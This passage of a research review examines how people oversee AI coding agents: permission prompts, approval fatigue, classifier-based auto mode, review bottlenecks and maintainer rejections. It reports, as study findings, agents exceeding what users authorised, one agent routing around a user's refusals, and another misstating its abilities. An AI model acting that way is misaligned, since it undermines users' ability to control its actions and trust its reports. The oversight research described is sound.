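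None of this can undo what an agent does outside the project. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system for restoring an agent's earlier state, can't reverse network requests or calls to external services. If the theatre's agent has tested the reset email on real customers, they will still have the email after the developer restores every file. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back what an agent had done, and even fewer could undo external effects such as payments.

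Discarding a whole task is also wasteful when only its later steps went wrong. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 12 experienced users of coding agents said that continuing after a mistake risked spreading it, while restarting threw away good work. The researchers built VibeTrace, which shows a run as a sequence of steps and lets the user return to any earlier step, give a correction, and start a new branch from there. The theatre's developer could go back to the step where the agent designed the table for reset codes, tell it about the shared addresses, and keep everything it had done before that.

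### What users do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the main study of how people's supervision of agents changes with experience. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat.

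New users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's news report on the study, instead emphasizes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

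Both readings fit the data, which don't distinguish a user who watches closely and sees nothing wrong from one who isn't watching. A higher interruption rate is also only weak evidence of better supervision. Missing context and corrections accounted for 32% of interruptions. Others happened because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%), or because the user already had enough help (7%). If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they stop Claude to supply context or correct it in about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

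To decide between the readings, researchers would need to know how many of the agent's mistakes each group catches, and how late. On present evidence, experienced users probably check fewer individual actions, but it is not known whether they catch as many mistakes.

Data from outside the company suggest that most correction happens between turns. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. Waiting for a 45-second turn to end does little harm, but when a turn lasts most of an hour, the agent will have finished all the work that depends on a mistake before the user corrects it.

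Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely ask. Both findings can be true because users rarely interrupt, too. When Claude stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request.

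### What developers want to control

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey published in November, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked people why they grant agents autonomy and what they would prefer, which logs don't record. They recruited current users of coding agents in August and September through social media, referrals and the research platform Prolific. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks, suspiciously fast responses and a few that looked machine-written. The respondents lived in 25 countries, with 64% in the United States, and had used agents for a median of 12 months. The sample isn't representative, and the answers describe what people remember doing.

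Surveyed developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, on a scale from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. In testing, 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy, compared with 34% in planning, but some supervised testing closely and others left planning entirely to the agent. The remaining 70% of the variation includes measurement error and individual developers' habits for particular activities. Setting the same default level of autonomy for every developer would therefore suit many of them badly, even if the default varied by activity.

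Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Permission prompts are designed to catch risky commands, so they do little about these more common problems.

Of the people surveyed, 65% wanted the agent to pause before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. People tended to want check-ins where they had seen agents go wrong. Among those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when a task took more than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

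### Two prototypes

If developers differ this much, an agent could learn each one's preferences. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built *Hedwig*, a coding agent that does so. They first surveyed 21 engineers, most of them very experienced, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. Hedwig's own code enforces fixed rules, so the language model can't break them. For everything else, a simple statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change and how often the developer has rejected similar ones. In the demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a note for later inspection, and those below 0.20 made the agent stop and ask. Each decision the developer makes adjusts the weights of the features.

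The evaluation was small and involved no real users. The researchers invented a cautious and a permissive developer, trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions for each, and ran two small tasks once. For the cautious developer, another language model judged that four actions needed a check-in. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others, while Claude Code, with the same preferences in an instruction file, stopped for two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig made four unnecessary check-ins and Claude Code made none. A larger worry is that Hedwig takes an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wants fewer check-ins, when a developer who approves without reading would have the same rate.

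A developer needs to see what her agents are doing before she can redirect them. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows several agents at once, with a feed of their actions, a timeline and their files. The developer can send a message that redirects an agent's current turn, or edit the task description, which the agent reads when the turn ends.

Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about agents' runs, such as how an agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. With AgentGUI they took an average of 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and answered 93% of questions correctly instead of 80%. One participant's very low score with the existing dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. The participants looked up facts in recorded runs and did not steer a working agent, so the study did not test whether finding facts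 faster helps people step in sooner or give better corrections.

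## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

A permission prompt blocks an action until a person agrees to it, but this is weaker control than it appears. If the agent tries to delete the customer table, the theatre's developer can reject the command and keep her data only if she notices it among all the harmless ones. The way prompts work makes her unlikely to notice.

### Why people stop reading

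Few approval requests deserve rejection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. An automated reviewer rejected seven of those 720. If the reviewer was right, a user who approved all 720 without reading them would have made the correct decision 99% of the time.

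The prompts also give people little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched prompts off or otherwise let actions through automatically, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. Prompts typically show the command but not its effect on files. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

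Stopping also takes time, because the agent waits until the user answers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One said that prompts defeat the purpose of being faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The researchers then surveyed others, and of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

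People pay less attention when they have to approve many actions in a row, a problem called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both described it as a core vulnerability in submissions to a US government consultation, and that Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person.

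### What approval rates can show

The largest public figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported in March. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, but the figure alone is weak evidence of that. If about 1% of requests deserve a rejection, as in OpenAI's snapshot, a perfectly attentive user would approve about 99%.

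The contrast with plans is more informative, although it also has two explanations. People probably read plans more closely. A plan also contains much more that a user might want to change, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a revision. A developer might reject a plan because she dislikes where it puts the reset codes, even if she doesn't think the plan is dangerous. She has no such reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

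Users' settings show more directly that many have given up on approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

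To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

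The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a second model that screens actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The two agreement figures in the table follow from the published totals. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, the testers would have caught six commands that the classifier missed, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

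The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for a developer responsible for a live system. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

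The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people at different points. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts and may make up a disproportionate share of those who reached 50. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap, so it is hard to know how much of the fall comes from tiredness.

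Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result of the experiment, which it published in the article that announced the classifier as a default. It also reported there that teams using the classifier submit about 25% more pull requests. The experiment's results cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. The classifier probably did not get its score that way, since in an earlier test it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions by Anthropic's employees.

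Data from real use point in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

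People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. There were few prompts, they described each action in plain language, and more than a third deserved a rejection. Buying an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass is also easier to recognise as a problem than a destructive shell command. The two experiments are too different to compare directly, but together they suggest that people miss dangerous commands largely because such commands are rare and hard to read.

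Neither experiment tested whether people can judge a design from approval prompts. The command that creates the theatre's flawed table of reset codes is safe to run, so a careful user and a good classifier would both approve it.

### Careful reviewers and careless approvals

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 64 of them (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the less careful code reviewers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

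Of the seven types of action the survey asked about, developers were least likely to approve requests to read passwords and other sensitive files with little or no checking (21% often did so), and most likely to do this for access to the internet and connected tools (36%). Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate by checking the remaining prompts more closely, and in many of the comparisons they checked less.

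Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. Only 46 developers knew of none, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

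These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it is often sensible. But developers who inspected diffs were less likely to skip checking four of the most sensitive types of action before approving them, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, which a command usually doesn't.

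### Letting a classifier decide

Several companies have responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can normally read files, and edit them inside the project, without a check. For most other actions, a classifier allows or blocks the action based on what the user asked for and how much harm the action could do. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

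OpenAI introduced a similar system for Codex in April. Gomes and McPeak describe another for the coding tool Cursor and give the same reason for it, that people stop reading the prompts after seeing enough of them. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans from 14 August. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code. A person must still approve some actions, such as those the user has written a rule to be asked about, and users can return to manual approval at any time.

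The best argument for the change is that attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending every risky action for review can be less safe than sending fewer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent makes 500 requests a day, five of them dangerous. A reviewer who catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops one every four days on average. If a filter shows her only 20 requests a day, four of them dangerous, and she catches half of those, she stops two a day, even though the filter misses one dangerous request a day. The paper's results come from modelling, without human reviewers.

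The gain in this example depends on people judging exceptions much better than they judge a long stream of requests. Yan tested a similar setup with a second group, for whom a model handled eight routine actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the first group, which reviewed every action. With only 18 actions, though, reviewing them all caused little fatigue. A third group set standing rules in advance and blocked 20 percentage points less than the first, mainly because they chose "ask me" for most rules and then approved most of what came up. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to how much a person is blocking.

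In the commercial systems, people see very few exceptions. OpenAI's reviewer rejected seven actions in the snapshot, and Codex found another way forward in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The classifier therefore has to provide most of the protection, and when it wrongly allows an action, usually nobody checks the action.

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The company called the system a large improvement for people who had switched all checks off and "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts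 that the classifier is better than constant prompts but points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed. Willison also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

On current evidence, the classifier is probably safer than manual approval for most users, because they don't read most approval prompts. The evidence that it is safer is much weaker for the minority who do.

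### Losing sight of the agent

The main objection is that prompts, even if tiresome, keep people in touch with the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who rarely have to intervene lose situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening and what it implies. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they then have to step in when they need that awareness most.

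One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues found individual permission messages easy to understand but no longer knew what the agent was doing once it could bypass them. After another practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. A rejection can mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this at all", and the prompt doesn't distinguish between them. When a classifier rejects an action and the agent continues by itself, the user may not learn about the rejection.

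This objection is strongest against switching prompts off and putting nothing in their place. But someone who approves hundreds of commands without reading them isn't well informed either. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. Such a record only helps if someone reads it, and just 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

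Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the whole batch as a diff. For the password reset, the developer might see the new table together with the code that uses it. She would then have a much better chance of noticing the assumption about email addresses than if she were prompted for each command. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to check that the reviewer is still paying attention, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A reviewer who misses the errors could take a break or hand over to someone else. They warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

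## How much human time review takes, and what happens when output exceeds it

The maintainer reviewing the password reset pull request has more time than someone answering a permission prompt, but he also has much more to understand. The time he needs depends very little on how quickly the agent wrote the code.

### What a reviewer has to work out

The maintainer has to work out the purpose of the change, which is quick here because the developer's instruction was short. He then follows the effects of the change into code that the diff doesn't show. To catch the agent's mistake about shared email addresses, he has to look at the customer table and notice that the tests never cover shared addresses. He also judges whether the new code fits the project, for example whether the site already had a way to send one-time codes.

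Much of code review happens in conversation. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026), a paper on AI review tools, describes how human reviewers ask questions, negotiate design trade-offs, request evidence and share knowledge of the project. A maintainer can ask a colleague who wrote the code why she stored the codes by email address, and she will probably remember, but a developer who submits an agent's code may never have thought about the question.

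*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations, each about a specific piece of changed code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Attempts to understand the code, such as asking why the author had removed something, made up 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on code by other people and 17% on code by agents. Reviewers were also more likely to tell an agent what to change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness (33% of comments, compared with 12% for code by people). This may be because agents' code needs less explanation or because reviewers don't expect a useful answer, but the data don't show which.

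None of this work goes faster because an agent wrote the code in ten minutes instead of two days, and some of it takes longer. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the measure of steerability, found that agents' patches were consistently longer than the reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks from real projects. This was true even when the agents solved most of the tasks. Wang and colleagues also point out that tests don't always reduce the work of checking. Tests that the agent writes together with the code are not independent evidence, and the reviewer has to check whether they capture what the user wanted.

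### A queue with room for ten changes a day

Suppose the maintainer can review 10 changes a day on average, and λ changes arrive per day at random times. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

W = 1 / (10 − λ) days

| Changes arriving per day | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
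| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | no stable average | grows by 2 a day |

The review takes a tenth of a day, so even at 8 changes a day, a change spends most of its half-day waiting. Going from 8 to 9.5 changes a day adds less than a fifth to the maintainer's work but makes everyone wait four times as long. This happens because changes arrive unevenly, and the maintainer can't use a quiet hour to review changes that haven't arrived yet. If six arrive in one morning, a reviewer with time to spare soon catches up, but one who is busy 95% of the time may carry the backlog for days.

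The model assumes a single reviewer who has a fixed capacity and takes changes in order of arrival. It also assumes that changes arrive independently and that review times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution). Real projects differ on all of these points. A developer who starts five agents before lunch submits her changes in a burst, which lengthens waits. A maintainer with a long queue may read faster, which shortens waits but makes the review worse. The half-day and two-day figures are only illustrations. The growing backlog at 12 changes a day depends on almost none of these assumptions. After 20 working days, 40 changes are waiting, and the maintainer would need four days to clear them even if no more arrived.

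When reviewers are near the limit of their time, small increases in the work per change matter a lot. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations averaged 1.76 comments when people reviewed other people's code and were 11.8% longer when they reviewed agents' code, which is about one extra comment in every five conversations. In one long exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its change to a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it could not create pull requests.

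If every review took 11.8% longer, the maintainer's capacity would fall from 10 changes a day to 8.9. With eight changes arriving a day, the average time a change spends waiting and being reviewed would roughly double, to just over a day. This estimate is rough because the number of comments is a poor measure of review time. Only 6,519 of the conversations were about agents' code with a person as first reviewer, and those agents predate today's by at least a year.

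When more changes arrive than reviewers can handle, either the changes wait, people produce fewer of them, more reviewers join, or each change gets less review.

### How much more there is to review

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic released these figures while preparing to go public, when it had a commercial interest in showing rapid progress.

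Anthropic also reports that human code review has become "a new bottleneck". It explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing a change used to take 60% of the total time and reviewing it 40%. If writing becomes eight times faster and review stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

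1 / (0.40 + 0.60/8) ≈ 2.1

Even if writing took no time at all, the factor could not exceed 2.5.

The eightfold figure also implies that review has changed. Suppose an engineer spent 10% of her time in 2024 reviewing colleagues' code. If each line still took as long to review, eight times as much code would take 80% of her time. If she had spent 15%, it would take 120%. Anthropic counts merged code, so this code is not waiting for review. Its engineers must be spending far more time on review, far less on each line, or both. An AI reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

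In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), reporting on the filing for Anthropic's share offering, put Claude's share of its own code at 90%. This isn't necessarily an increase since June, when Anthropic's leaders were already estimating 90% or more. Their estimate included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covered only merged code.

The problem extends beyond programmers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked about six hours for every hour an employee worked. Non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded with what the researchers call "meta-work", such as building tools to see what their agents are doing.

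Evidence from outside Anthropic is patchier. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that on a small but growing share of the days contributors worked, one person's merged changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models estimated those times, so the trend is more informative than the level. Navigara Research's *Two comparisons, two different answers* (2026) reports that performance per engineer rose 130% in a year, but that the change over the latest quarter can't be distinguished from zero. Navigara sells tools for measuring engineering work and scores performance by its own method, so its figures are weak evidence.

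### How much of the extra code is useful

More code would matter less to reviewers if it came with equally more useful work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase implies for the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. In the simplest version, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, and AI speeds up only the code. Output then rises by a factor of

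U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises by a factor of about 2.8. The result barely changes if code and other work can replace each other more or less easily than the formula assumes. After allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5.

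The true figure could be lower. In METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines per task when allowed to use AI (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, the estimate falls to about two. People also use agents to write things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

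Producing eight times the code for 2.5 times the output means producing about three times as much code per unit of useful work. If Kwa's central estimate is right, a team that still read all its code would have to read about three times as much to get the same result as before.

### Whether the whole job gets faster

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial to measure the net effect of AI tools on how long tasks take. Experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools are now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current agents, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time they save.

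METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the newly recruited ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time AI saves, because many of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI never entered the trial. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say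 how long each task had taken.

METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say how much more. It has since tried cheaper methods. In one, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13. These estimates cover only tasks people had chosen to give to an agent, so they overstate the effect on the whole job. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and value, because someone who finishes more tasks may not produce much more of what their team wants.

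These methods all measure the effect on the person working with the agent. If the developer saves three hours on the password reset but the maintainer spends two extra hours reviewing it, they would measure a saving of three hours, although the project saved only one.

### Less work, but harder work

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of the developers who answered agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. More than half (55%) found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 2% said reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging.

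Wu and colleagues also asked people how mentally demanding they found ten kinds of supervision. Understanding and reviewing code they had not written ranked highest, with 59% rating it very or extremely demanding, followed by tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

Yet 83% said agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said tasks took less mental effort. Half of all respondents both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five of the ten kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding. These answers are compatible because an agent can remove hours of routine coding and leave a shorter day spent mostly on concentrated checking. One respondent said that moving from writing code to reviewing it had changed how fatigue felt over a long week.

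Wu and colleagues didn't record how many hours people spent on review. Their survey of current users also missed anyone who had given up on agents because checking took too long, so the share who feel better off is probably lower among developers in general.

### Which way out people take

Some developers produce less with agents than they could. In the survey, 38% said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. But the figures from Anthropic and GitHub show that total output has still grown. Code waiting for review can't account for most of the growth at Anthropic either, since the company's figures count code that has already passed review.

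Extra human reviewers seem to be in short supply. Half of the surveyed developers required additional human review for high-risk changes, but only 21% said another developer helped review agent-generated code. Teams without extra reviewers can use AI reviewers or review code more lightly. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked for both practices in the records of popular open-source projects on GitHub. They counted reviews of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, then compared agents' pull requests with people's in projects where they had data on both.

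| Recorded review | Agent-written, all projects (33,596) | Agent-written, shared projects (9,616) | Human-written, shared projects (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI reviewers only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI reviewers | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 4% | 6% | 17% |

Across all projects, 84% of the agents' pull requests show no sign of a human reviewer. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. Maintainers of these projects apparently did not ignore agents' work more often than people's. In the remaining projects, only about 10% of agents' pull requests show a human reviewer, so the review rate varies widely between projects.

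People's comments in the reviews differed more. On agent-written pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, agent-written pull requests received about 0.43 human comments each, and human-written ones about 0.74. These counts still include comments that only say "thanks" or "done".

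Someone may have read a change that has no recorded review, because maintainers can read and merge a change without commenting. Duma and colleagues also don't report how many of the unreviewed pull requests were merged, so maintainers may have ignored some of them. They did not adjust for size or difficulty, and agents may have submitted simpler changes. Their results are fairly good evidence that there is little visible human review in these projects, but they don't show that agents caused this. They cite earlier research in which human review was already brief, with few reviewers and quick approvals.

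Reviewing less can be sensible when mistakes are easy to fix or the author rarely makes them. Anthropic says its staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often over the past year, and that many of them now consider Claude's code about as good as human code. But if equal quality means as many errors per line, eight times the code contains eight times as many errors. The error rate would have to fall by seven-eighths to keep the number of errors the same.

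Developers appear to review agents' work differently from other code. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 7% reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code in roughly the same way as other pull requests, and 57% paid more attention to whether the changes were unnecessarily large or complex. This extra care takes time that many developers don't have. Wu and colleagues also found that people who rated certain kinds of supervision as more demanding were more likely to approve code they did not fully understand.

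## How well reviewers find faults in plausible work

The time spent on a review is a poor measure of its accuracy. One maintainer might spend an hour on the password reset and approve it, while another opens the customer table after five minutes and notices that some couples share an address. An accurate reviewer finds most of the faults in submitted work (a high detection rate) and rarely rejects sound work. Accuracy is harder to measure than time, because someone has to know independently which changes were faulty.

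### Why generated work is hard to judge

Reviewers can often tell from muddled code and a vague description that a programmer hasn't understood a problem. These signs are less useful with an agent, which usually writes tidy code and a confident description whether or not its solution is right. Pete Hodgson, head of technology at Tribe AI, says in LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) that bugs are harder to find "because everything looks so thorough and professional".

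Tests can repeat the mistake they should catch, as the theatre agent's tests did with shared addresses. Tests from established projects have gaps too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, experienced engineers examined suspect tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark built from real projects. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common judgment was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

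Reviewers can find some faults only by looking beyond the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) analysed 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. One reviewer wrote only that the agent should use a function the project already had. Reviewers may read the surrounding code without mentioning it, so 6.5% is a lower limit on how often they look at it.

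Design faults may not show for months. A table that stores reset codes by email address causes little trouble until the theatre lets customers change their email address, and then someone has to rebuild it. Hodgson considers AI-generated code solid in its low-level details but mediocre in design, a weakness that shows later as the code gets harder to maintain. The delay also makes it hard for reviewers to improve, because they rarely learn which approvals were mistakes.

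### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) compared test results with maintainers' judgement. METR paid four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 pull requests by AI agents. About nine in ten had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. The pull requests covered 95 tasks and came from five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change.

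Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past. They accepted 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, compared with 35 points without it. Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

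The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the reported problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or it was of poor quality, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's standards. These reasons shifted as models improved. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional changes that passed fell short on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

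The maintainers turned down almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. On average they rated these changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 changes, so it could easily be off by 13 points in either direction, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

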